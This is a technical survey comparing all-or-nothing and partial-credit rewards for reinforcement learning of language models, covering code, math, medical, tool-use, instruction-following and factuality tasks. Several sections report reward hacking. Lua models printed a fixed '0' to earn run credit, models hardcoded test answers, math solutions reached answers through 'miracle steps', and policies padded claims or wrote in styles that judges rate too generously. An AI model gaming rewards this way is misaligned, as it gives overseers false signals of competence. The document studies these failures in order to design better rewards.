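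An answer that gives the right dose and meets the other criteria scores highest under either reward, so a policy that can produce one doesn't face this choice. The conflict arises when the right answer is hard to reach and the other credit is easy to get, which is also when developers most want partial credit.

### Paying for the share of tests passed

The usual partial credit for code is the pass rate, the share of tests a program passes. It always meets the ranking requirement, because a program that passes every test scores 1 and any other program scores less. But the margin can be small. With 100 tests, a program that fails one scores 0.99.

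In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the pass rate with a binary reward on about 3,500 Python problems from programming competitions and interview practice. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters for 768 updates, with 16 programs per problem, and kept every other setting the same. For one model, they repeated the comparison with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of 403 held-out problems that each model solved in a single attempt, and the percentage it solved at least once in 16 attempts.

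| Model and algorithm | One attempt: binary | One attempt: pass rate | 16 attempts: binary | 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, the two rewards score within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four comparisons, and the binary reward is ahead in the fourth. With 16 attempts, the binary reward is ahead by about two points in all four. This gap is small. In the first comparison, the binary run solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate run missed, and missed 8 that the pass-rate run solved. Still, the results show no sign that partial credit helped the models solve harder problems.

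Under GRPO, the model trained on pass rates was clearly ahead early in training, but the model trained on binary rewards then caught up. The early lead was much weaker under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the differences between partly correct programs when few programs pass every test.

They also tried two refinements on the first model. One gave more weight to difficult tests, and the model solved 40.4% of problems in one attempt and 55.3% in 16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward after that, which should have kept the fast start and avoided any later distortion. With this one, the model solved 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as with the binary reward alone.

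### Why updates from partly correct programs cancel

The pass rate gave varied rewards, with at least three different values in 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates. They took an early version of the policy and found 392 problems where all 16 of its programs failed but the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 could supply a correct solution. They applied one small update based on the 16 pass rates and measured whether it made the correct solution more likely.

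On average, the update left the probability of the correct solution almost unchanged. When the researchers added a reworded version of that solution to the group, the probability rose clearly under either reward. They then applied the update from each failed program separately. Within the same group, some updates moved the policy toward the correct solution and others moved it away, so they mostly cancelled out when combined.

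In one example, a program has to fill a grid so that each cell holds the product of all the other cells' values, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied all the values together and divided by each cell's value in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers grew so large that it ran out of time. Another attempt used a workable method but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Scoring by pass rate therefore gave more credit to an approach that could not solve the problem than to one that needed only a small fix.

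To find out how common this was, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare every failed program with the correct solution. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the solution and easy to fix, and as harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow or relied on shortcuts that happened to pass tests. In 318 of the 392 groups, the policy had written both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 57.4% of all the groups, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

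The first figure held up better when the team changed the judge's instructions or replaced the judge with GPT-5.4. The rate at which harmful programs ranked highest stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%, while the rate of conflicting advantages fell as low as 21.5%. The measurement also depends on the choice of reference solution, because a problem may have several good algorithms and an update toward a different one could look like no progress. Even so, the analysis fits the training results. The pass rate ranks right programs above wrong ones, but when every program in a group is wrong, it often ranks them in an unhelpful order.

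### Paying for code that runs

Some rewards give credit for even less than passing a test. In *Agnostics* (2025), Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues trained models to write in programming languages that are rare in training data, such as Lua and Fortran. Most early attempts in such a language fail, so they tried giving a 4-billion-parameter model 0.2 for a Lua program that ran without an error but printed the wrong output, and 1 for a program that passed every test.

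The share of reward from programs that ran rose faster than the share from correct programs. The model often called its answer a "draft" and then wrote a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" without attempting the problem. On held-out problems from Codeforces, a competition site, two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6%, while a model trained on the binary reward solved 24.8%.

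The difference was less clear on a second test, based on LiveCodeBench problems. The partial-credit models solved 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0% for the binary model. But two other binary runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%, so the ranges overlap. The partial reward slowed the learning of Lua but didn't prevent it, since all of these models improved on the original, which solved 11%.

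A right program earned five times as much as a wrong one here, so the ranking requirement held easily. The trouble came from the average. Suppose an honest attempt passes every test with probability p and crashes or runs out of time with probability c. Its expected reward is p + 0.2(1 − p − c). A program that prints "0" earns a certain 0.2. The honest attempt is the better choice only if

$$p > \frac{c}{4}$$

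Under the partial-credit rubric, a policy whose Lua programs crash 60% of the time would earn more by trying to solve a problem than by printing "0" only if it succeeded in more than 15% of its attempts. Under a binary reward, printing "0" earns nothing on nearly every problem.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, the examples that appear in the problem statement. The models then tended to write the expected answers directly into the code. The researchers settled on a binary reward, which was enough to start training even when the model solved as few as 0.09% of the problems, with a group size of 32 and some advice on the language in the prompt.

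Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, went much further with partial credit. They had found that about 60% of failed programs in their benchmark printed the wrong output and about 25% printed nothing, and they wanted a reward that distinguished these failures from syntax errors. A program earns 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This functional score makes up 60% of the total reward, and a scan for insecure code supplies the other 40%.

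Under these rules, a one-line program that prints "0" gets 0.6 for function. With full marks for security, its total is 0.76, compared with 1 for a perfect program. The incentive that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues encountered is therefore much larger here, although Sijwali and Saha don't report that their model exploited it.

Their evidence is too limited to show whether the stages helped. They tested a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 prompts. After continued training, 60% of its programs were valid Python, up from 45% before reinforcement learning. On one prompt, its program passed at least one test. Two other versions trained by reinforcement learning produced valid programs only 15% and 25% of the time. None of the runs used a binary reward for comparison. The reported average reward of 0.41 is also hard to reconcile with the formula, which would give at least 0.47 if 60% of the programs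 were valid and all of them passed the security scan.

Agentica and Together AI took the opposite approach with DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a 2025 coding model that they trained on 24,000 problems for two and a half weeks. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, they chose a binary reward, based on a sample of each problem's tests, because partial rewards could lead to reward hacking. For problems with many tests, training used the 15 most challenging, according to The Decoder's *Deepcoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint*. The model solved 60.6% of LiveCodeBench, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini and a strong result for a small open model at the time. This shows that a long training run can succeed with an all-or-nothing reward, but not how the same run would have gone with partial credit.

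### Right answers from invalid reasoning

A math checker usually evaluates only the final answer, so it also rewards solutions that reach the correct answer by accident. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied these false positives in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a binary reward. Four annotators sorted them into six types. In one type, the model tests a rule on a few cases and treats it as true for all. In another, it divides by x without checking whether x could be zero, but happens to get the correct answer.

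The researchers were most interested in what they call miracle steps, where a confused or failing argument suddenly produces the correct result. In one example, a model had to find every pair of functions that satisfied an equation. It tried two pairs, ran into contradictions, and then wrote down the correct pair with no derivation. It tested this pair for n = 1 and stated that it was the only solution, and a checker would give this answer full marks.

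The model may have memorised the answer. When it had to respond without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which it had used a miracle step and 63% for other false positives. Mang and colleagues think memorised answers are a likely cause of miracle steps, but they describe the link as a correlation. Whatever the cause, the binary reward reinforces these steps as strongly as a proof.

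They trained a second policy on a rubric reward. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a rubric for each of about 9,000 problems, with criteria aimed at the six types of error, such as checking the conditions of an operation or linking each step to the next. A separate 4-billion-parameter model was trained to give each solution a single score from 0 to 10 based on the rubric, which is implicit aggregation rather than a weighted sum.

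On AIME 2024, the researchers gave each policy up to 1,024 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a correct answer and valid reasoning. The policy trained with the binary reward solved 26.7% of the problems, and the one trained with the rubric reward solved 62.6%. When only the final answer was checked, the figures were 57.9% and 83.9%. Across the researchers' tests, the rubric reward reduced miracle steps from 175 cases to 50. Slips that didn't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions had become longer and more detailed.

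Partial credit did far better here than in the pass-rate experiments. One difference is that the pass rate scores a program's outputs, while these rubrics score the argument that has to support the answer. Another is that a stronger model, Gemini, had a large role in the training. It wrote the rubrics and supplied the scores the grader learned from. Mang and colleagues didn't test whether Gemini's direct ratings, without a rubric, would have worked as well. Gemini also judged which solutions were valid in the final test. The team compared its verdicts with those of human annotators and found close agreement, with no bias toward the rubric-trained model. The improvement in plain answer accuracy doesn't depend on Gemini's verdicts.

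The rubric grader also missed some false positives. Of the correct-answer solutions it gave the top score of 10, 17.6% were false positives, compared with 98.2% of those it scored 0.

### Guessing

Binary rewards also encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right earns more than 0 on average, so a policy that maximises its score should always guess when unsure. Their main concern is that benchmarks encourage confident errors in this way, but the same arithmetic applies to training.

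Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. The developer chooses a confidence threshold t and tells the model about it. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability c, answering has an expected value of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75% sure.

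Partial credit alone doesn't solve this problem. An answer to the dose question might tell the parent to ask a pharmacist for the amount, but also state the interval, the daily maximum and the warning. It would score 0.3 on the five-criterion rubric. If the policy adds a dose that has a 30% chance of being right, the expected score rises to 0.45. The rubric gives a wrong dose the same score as no dose, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. To discourage guesses below 75% confidence, the rubric would need a separate criterion that takes off 15 points for a wrong dose, three times the 5 points that a right dose earns.

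### Ranking answers within right and wrong

Checkers also make the opposite mistake, rejecting right answers in an unexpected form. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to grade automatically. The best one never accepted a wrong answer, but it accepted only 68.4% of the right ones. A strict one accepted 10.1% of the right answers. A learned reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

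Their method, called HERO, uses the checker to sort answers into right and wrong and the reward model to rank the answers within each class. Let m be the answer's reward-model score, rescaled so that the lowest score in its class is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is

$$
r = \begin{cases}
-\alpha + 2\alpha\, m & \text{if the checker rejects the answer} \\
1 - \beta + 2\beta\, m & \text{if the checker accepts it}
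\end{cases}
$$

When α and β are both 0.05, wrong answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so an answer that the checker rejects can never outscore one that it accepts. The dense score here comes from a reward model trained on mathematics, but a rubric score could replace it in the formula.

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems with each reward. They used two sets of problems, one with answers the checker could handle and one with answers it tended to reject. They tested the models on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two that needed a language model to compare each answer with the reference.

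| Reward | Trained on easily checked problems: easy benchmarks | Same training: hard-to-check benchmarks | Trained on hard-to-check problems: easy benchmarks | Same training: hard-to-check benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Checker only | 58.3% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

HERO did best in every column. Its largest lead over the checker, 9.4 points, came after training on problems whose answers the checker tended to reject. The reward model alone did almost as well as HERO in that setting, so the benefit may have come largely from recovering right answers that the checker had rejected. The pass-rate experiments did not have this benefit.

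Adding the two signals worked less well. The researchers tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker, with the rest on the reward model. After training on easily checked problems with these sums, models scored between 55.9% and 58.7% on the easy benchmarks, about the same as with the checker alone. Even a weight of 0.9 guarantees that correct answers score above wrong ones only if both signals run from 0 to 1, and a reward model's raw scores are unbounded. In one run on the reward model alone, its average score rose from below 5 to above 40, while accuracy on the MATH-500 test set fell from about 75% to almost zero.

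HERO's narrow bands don't fully remove this danger. When a group contains only wrong answers, GRPO's rescaling makes the width of the band irrelevant, and the reward model's scores determine the whole update. The bands limit the reward model's influence only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Tao and colleagues found that in these mixed groups the reward model usually ranked right answers above wrong ones, though in about one group in seven it did little better than chance.

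But ranking the wrong answers seems to be the more useful half of the method. In one comparison, grading wrong answers while giving all right answers the same reward raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easily checked problems and from 62.2% to 68.4% on harder ones.

A rubric can also supply the ranking among wrong answers. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RGR-GRPO, in which OpenAI's o3 model writes a rubric for each problem. The rubric has factual criteria for the intermediate and final results and process criteria for the reasoning. An answer that meets all the factual criteria gets a reward of 1, even if its reasoning departs from the rubric. Any other answer gets the usual additive score over both kinds of criteria. As with the pass rate, a fully correct answer always gets the highest reward, but here the credit for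 wrong answers depends on the steps that lead to the result.

Bi and colleagues trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models on about 10,000 problems from several subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model beat one trained with a checker alone by an average of 7.0% on mathematics, 5.4% on physics, 8.4% on chemistry and 6.6% on general reasoning.

Partial credit accounts for only part of this difference, because RGR-GRPO also gives the policy guidance. The policy first writes seven answers. If none meets every criterion, it receives its best answer and a list of the criteria that answer missed, then writes an improved version as the eighth. It therefore learns from text that it wrote with detailed hints, which the checker-only policy never received. Under ordinary GRPO, without guidance, rubric scores still led to a higher average than either the checker or a graded comparison with the reference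 answer, which suggests that the rubric scores also helped on their own.

The graders also differed. Math-Verify, a program designed to compare mathematical answers, graded the checker-only policy, even though many of the policy's training problems came from other subjects. A 32-billion-parameter language model graded the rubric-trained policies. In tests by Tao and colleagues, Math-Verify recognised only 38.6% of right answers in awkward formats. Some of RGR-GRPO's lead could therefore come from a judge that recognises more right answers. Training a policy on a binary reward from the same judge would show how much.

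## Evidence from medicine, science and other open-ended tasks

Advice to a patient has no stored solution to check it against, so researchers usually compare a rubric with another kind of judgment, such as an overall rating. Most experiments on open-ended answers therefore compare one graded reward with another. Only a few also train a policy on a binary reward, and their results conflict.

### Five rewards, none of them binary

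In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science. Language models wrote the rubrics. They were asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and produced 7.5 on average. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged them. The main experiments compared five rewards.

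| Reward | What the judge reads besides the prompt and the answer | How the reward is formed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | nothing | one rating from 1 to 10 |
| Rating with reference | a reference answer | one rating from 1 to 10 |
| Generic rubric | four criteria, the same for every prompt | share of criteria met |
| Explicit aggregation | the prompt's own rubric | weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts |
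| Implicit aggregation | the prompt's own rubric | one rating from 1 to 10 |

Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with the plain rating, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. These gains are relative, so for a model that answers 35% of questions correctly, a 7% improvement is about 2.5 percentage points. Its lead over the rating with a reference answer was small.

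The generic rubric did poorly. Its criteria, which included being concise and containing correct information, didn't specify what information the judge should count as correct. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a rubric has to list the requirements and likely mistakes for each prompt.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the HealthBench answers, and HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, so the medical result partly measures how well the policy learned to satisfy this kind of grading. The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller but doesn't have this weakness, because the questions have an answer key.

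None of the five rewards is binary. The plain rating and implicit aggregation both give partial credit on a ten-point scale, and they differ mainly in that the judge for implicit aggregation also reads a list of criteria. The 31% gain is therefore evidence that it helps to tell the judge what a good answer contains. It doesn't show whether partial credit is better than a right-or-wrong reward, although later work sometimes cites it that way. For example, *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) credits the study with gains over a binary baseline, but the study didn't include one.

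The smaller experiment on HealthBench conversations helps show where the gain comes from. A policy trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written from the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by clinicians did about as well. A rubric written without a reference answer resulted in 32.0%. A reference answer alone, without any rubric, therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

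Gunjal and colleagues also tested simpler rubrics. Policies trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9%, against 37.2% for the full list, which suggests that the lesser criteria helped a little. Removing the labels showing each criterion's importance raised the score to 38.8%. The full-list run seems to have the same design as the one that scored 35.9% in the previous comparison, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

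The advantage of rubrics over plain ratings also varied with the judge. In a separate comparison, policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control than an overall rating but sometimes brittle. Combining rubrics with an overall rating may work better than either alone. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model graded answers from RewardBench v2, which tests how well a grader recognises the better answer. The model scored 77.0 with rubrics alone, 80.0 with an overall rating and 84.7 with both. This comparison involved no training, so it shows only that the two methods make partly different mistakes.

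### Large gains without a binary baseline

Bhattarai and colleagues, whose work is in the programme of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reported a much larger improvement. They used about 100,000 questions based on scientific and technical documents from a US government collection, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. The judge also received the passage that the question came from, so it could check facts that the policy had to supply from memory.

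On held-out questions, the original model earned 26.1% of the rubric points, a version trained to imitate answers from the same collection earned 41.8%, and the version trained with GRPO on the rubrics earned 71.7%. GPT-OSS-20B graded the answers both in training and in this test. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the GRPO-trained model may therefore have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly, and they had not yet compared the judge's scores with those of people or other judges.

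They also tested the policy on four sets of questions with known answers.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main, graduate-level science | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The science gains are the largest, and Bhattarai and colleagues think this is because the model learned from the rubrics to use scientific concepts carefully. But GPQA questions have four options, and the original model scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the gain could therefore come from a smaller change, such as learning to commit to an answer in the expected form. Diamond is also a subset of Main, and the gain on Diamond amounts to 16 questions.

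The study had one GRPO run, in which the policy learned a great deal from rubric scores. It had no binary baseline, so it doesn't show how much the same policy would have learned if a judge had read the same passage and marked each answer right or wrong.

Scale AI, which sells training data, reported a similar experiment with software tools in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026). The company trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,000 tasks that required searching databases, reading calendars or looking up customer records, often in many steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each attempt, and the reward was the share of essential criteria met. On MCP Atlas, Scale's test of such tasks, the average share of criteria met rose from 23.5% to 30.4%, and the share of tasks on which the model met at least three-quarters of the criteria rose from 7.7% to 17.3%.

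One sample attempt shows what partial credit can reward. The task was to report statistics on a company's billing complaints, give an employee's last login date and compare customer feedback. The model retrieved the billing tickets, looked up who had written the first comment on one of them and found that person's last login date. The method was right, but the model started from the wrong ticket. It then searched for the customer feedback with a finance tool and downloaded a listed company's share prices. Its final answer reported a 100% fall in complaints, although there had been 15 in the latest period. A reward for completing the whole task would be 0, while a fractional reward can still credit any correct steps.

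Dumitru and colleagues argue that with a binary reward, the model would have had nothing to learn from in most batches. Their figures make this plausible. If every task had a 7.7% chance of success, 53% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The true share would be higher, because the 7.7% figure counts attempts that met three-quarters of the criteria, not all of them. But they didn't train a policy on a binary reward, and the experiments with pass rates for code showed that varied rewards don't always lead to more correct answers.

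### A binary comparison with different questions

Li and colleagues compared a model trained on rubric scores with one trained on binary rewards. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn web documents into about 100,000 questions in ten subjects, each with a reference answer and a rubric of about 11 criteria. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on rubric scores averaged 52.7 over seven tests, compared with 48.3 for the model trained on binary rewards. On HealthBench, the rubric-trained model scored 41.5 and the binary-trained model scored 36.1.

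The binary policy was trained on questions with short answers that a program could check, following an earlier project called Webscale-RL, while the rubric policy was trained to write open-ended answers. Training on longer answers could improve performance on HealthBench regardless of the reward.

Another comparison used the same questions with different rewards but did not include the binary reward. The table gives scores on HealthBench and IFEval (a test of following explicit instructions about things like length, keywords and format), and the average score on the other six tests.

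| Reward, all on the same questions | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of six tests without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 44.4 | 34.2 | 52.1 |
| Generic rubric | 46.0 | 45.7 | 52.8 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.1 | 10.5 | 52.2 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.3 |

The question-specific rubrics came last on HealthBench. They lead the overall average only because of IFEval, and without it the four rewards are within 0.8 points of one another. Li and colleagues suggest that a good reference answer already contains the facts and warnings that HealthBench scores, while IFEval depends on constraints that vary from prompt to prompt. The HealthBench results are the opposite of those in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where generic criteria did badly. The studies used different models, judges and questions, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

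### Every instruction, or a share of them

A request with several instructions allows a more direct test, since either kind of reward can be calculated from the same verdicts. In one example from *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a user wants a list of hikes in the Ozarks, with each trail's name in bold, italics and underlining, the hikes sorted by duration, and two earlier suggestions replaced. An answer met six of the seven criteria but put the names only in bold. It would get 0.86 if the reward were the share of criteria met, and 0 if the reward were all-or-nothing.

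He and colleagues, mostly researchers at Meta, trained the company's Llama 4 Maverick model on rubric verdicts. They compared their standard all-or-nothing reward with the fraction of criteria met and with an equal mixture of the two. They tested each version on 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics. The figures are the percentage of answers that met every criterion.

| Reward | Instructions in one message | Instructions from earlier messages | Developer's standing instructions | Reported average |
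|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Equal mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

On average, the all-or-nothing reward did best, 4.5 points ahead of the fraction. But two of the other rows look wrong. The mixture's reported average is 55.7, the same as the score in its first column, but its three scores average 52.8. In the last row, the model does much better with earlier messages than with a single message, while every other model in the paper shows the opposite pattern, so those two scores may have been swapped. Neither problem affects the all-or-nothing reward's lead, but the order of the other two is uncertain.

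The test also favours the winning all-or-nothing reward, because both require an answer to meet every criterion. He and colleagues mention this match as a likely reason for the result. A policy trained on the fraction of criteria met might meet more criteria in total and still pass less often, but the paper doesn't report the total. Scores on two tests from outside the project also rose after all-or-nothing training, by 0.1 points on IFEval and 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, a set of difficult conversations, but the paper gives no scores on them for the other two rewards.

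He and colleagues also suggest that a judge's mistakes on individual criteria make the fraction of criteria met a noisier reward. Mistakes affect the all-or-nothing reward too. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria and each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. A perfect answer then gets no reward 34% of the time, while an answer that misses three criteria earns the reward only if the judge gets all three wrong. The all-or-nothing reward is therefore often too harsh, but it seldom rewards a poor answer. Under the fraction, one criterion wrongly marked as met is enough to put a poor answer ahead of its group.

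### Partial credit for web applications

Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, got the opposite result. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the company's Ling-3.0-Flash model to build small interactive web pages. For each task, a rubric listed what the page should show when it loads and how it should respond to clicks and typing. A language model checked the code against these requirements.

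The binary reward was 1 if the page met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The graded reward had several levels. A page with the wrong output format or errors in its source code got 0, and one that was likely to crash got 0.1. Any other page got

$$r = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P)$$

where P is the total penalty for unmet requirements, capped just below 1. More important requirements and more serious failures carry larger penalties.

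Jin and colleagues tested the model on MiniAppBench, a set of requests for such pages. Before reinforcement learning, 26.85% of its pages passed. The pass rate was 27.00% after training on the binary reward and 33.00% after training on the graded reward. These are averages of eight test runs, but the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

Here the graded reward won on a test that counts passes, so its advantage doesn't depend on being tested with the same scoring it was trained on. The result also differs from that of the earlier experiment with Lua programs, in which credit for code that merely ran taught the model to print a fixed string. Both rewards give about 0.2 for working code that does nothing useful, but the Lua reward had no values between 0.2 and 1, while the web page reward rises with each requirement met. A real attempt at a web page will therefore usually earn more than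 an empty page, even if it's far from perfect.

The experiment changed two things at once, because the graded reward gave partial credit for requirements and also separated broken code from code that runs. Testing a third reward, with the same code checks but all-or-nothing credit for requirements, would show how much each change contributed.

Jin and colleagues then asked the judge which lines probably caused each failure, so that the update could weight lines differently instead of applying a single advantage to the whole page. If a page did worse than its group, those lines got up to three times the usual weight, so the model learned most strongly to avoid them. If it did better, those lines kept their normal weight and the rest of the code got 1.2 times as much. This raised the pass rate from 33.00% to 41.25%, a larger gain than from replacing the binary reward. Discouraging the faulty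 lines in every page, including the better ones, gave only 37.00%.

These two papers are also developers' own accounts of training on rubrics, but one favours partial credit and the other favours right-or-wrong rewards. Both describe additional training on an existing model, so neither shows which reward a company used for a public release.

### All-or-nothing rewards for factual accuracy

Partial credit seems natural for long answers, which can contain dozens of factual claims. One such reward, VeriScore, breaks an answer into separate claims, checks each against documents and returns the share that the documents support. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared VeriScore with a binary reward. In the binary version, a verifier checks the whole answer against relevant web passages and gives 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

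The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. In the last column, a judge compares its answers to general requests with another model's. A higher score means the judge prefers Qwen3-8B's answers more often.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality rating, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
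| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

On long answers, the binary reward was only slightly better than VeriScore at reducing false claims, though its lead was larger for a 4-billion-parameter model (37.7% against 46.9%). The difference in answer quality was clearer. The VeriScore policy became much less useful on general requests, while the binary policy stayed about as useful as before. Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore policy tended to write generalities that were true but not very informative.

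This can happen because the score is the share of claims that are true. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 0.8, and adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 0.9 without correcting anything. Under the binary reward, the padded answer still gets 0 until the model corrects or removes both false claims, and each added claim is another chance to make a mistake.

When every answer in a group contains false claims, VeriScore can reinforce some of those claims, just as the dose rubric could reinforce a wrong dose. The binary reward gives the lowest possible score to any answer in which the verifier finds an error, so that answer's advantage can never be positive.

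On short questions, much of the improvement came from the model saying it didn't know the answer. This reward gives 1 for "I don't know" because that reply contradicts nothing, whereas a standard binary reward does not. After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about less well-known subjects. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

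On its own, this reward would favour never answering, because a model that is right with probability c earns c on average by answering and 1 by saying "I don't know". The penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this if it is strong enough. With a weaker penalty, Chen and colleagues saw the model switch to very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training when a version lost more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability, which helped to keep the model useful.

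Tests of several variants show that the design needed both a binary scale and a strict check of the whole answer. Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward by giving 1 to answers in which at least half the claims were supported, and the quality of general answers still fell. In another variant, they kept their own verifier and documents but asked for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The policy then learned to write in styles that the verifier rated too generously.

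### Separating partial credit from everything else

To measure the effect of partial credit, an experiment has to keep the prompts, the criteria and the judge the same and change only how verdicts are converted into a reward. The AdvancedIF comparison comes closest to this. Partial credit did worse there than the binary reward, but the test itself is scored by the binary rule. The 0-to-10 rating of factual accuracy also did worse than a binary reward with the same verifier, but the two rewards differed in what the verifier had to judge. The web experiment is the strongest evidence in favor of partial credit.

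The policies differed in how often they could earn full reward, which may explain part of the conflict. Maverick already met every criterion on about half of the test prompts, so if its training prompts were similar, most groups would have contained both successes and failures. The web model's binary run improved so little that it may seldom have had such groups. Jin and colleagues give this explanation, but they don't report how many groups had identical rewards, which would test it directly.

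The tasks also differ in how much an unmet requirement harms the user. A web page with one broken button is still mostly usable, so a score of 0.9 describes it fairly. A biography with one invented fact in ten may mislead a reader who can't tell which fact is invented, so the same score is too generous.

*Rubrics as Rewards* could have included a binary baseline without new rubrics or changes to the judge. For explicit aggregation, the judge already returned a separate verdict on every criterion, so Gunjal and colleagues could have given 1 to answers that met all the essential criteria and 0 to the rest. This would have taken another training run for each domain.

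## What rubrics cost to write and to apply

Gunjal and colleagues could compare several rewards at little cost because language models had already written the rubrics. Writing rubrics by hand is much slower, but a developer pays for it once and can reuse the rubrics in later training runs. Grading costs money for every answer the policy writes.

### Writing a rubric by hand

A rubric writer starts by working out what a good answer needs, including points the prompt doesn't ask for. When a parent asks about a dose, for example, a pharmacist would also mention the daily maximum. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call such points implicit requirements. They tested three commercial "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. Missing implicit requirements and failing to connect information from different sources made up 45% to 50% of these systems'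 failures, so a rubric that only restates the prompt would overlook many of the weaknesses.

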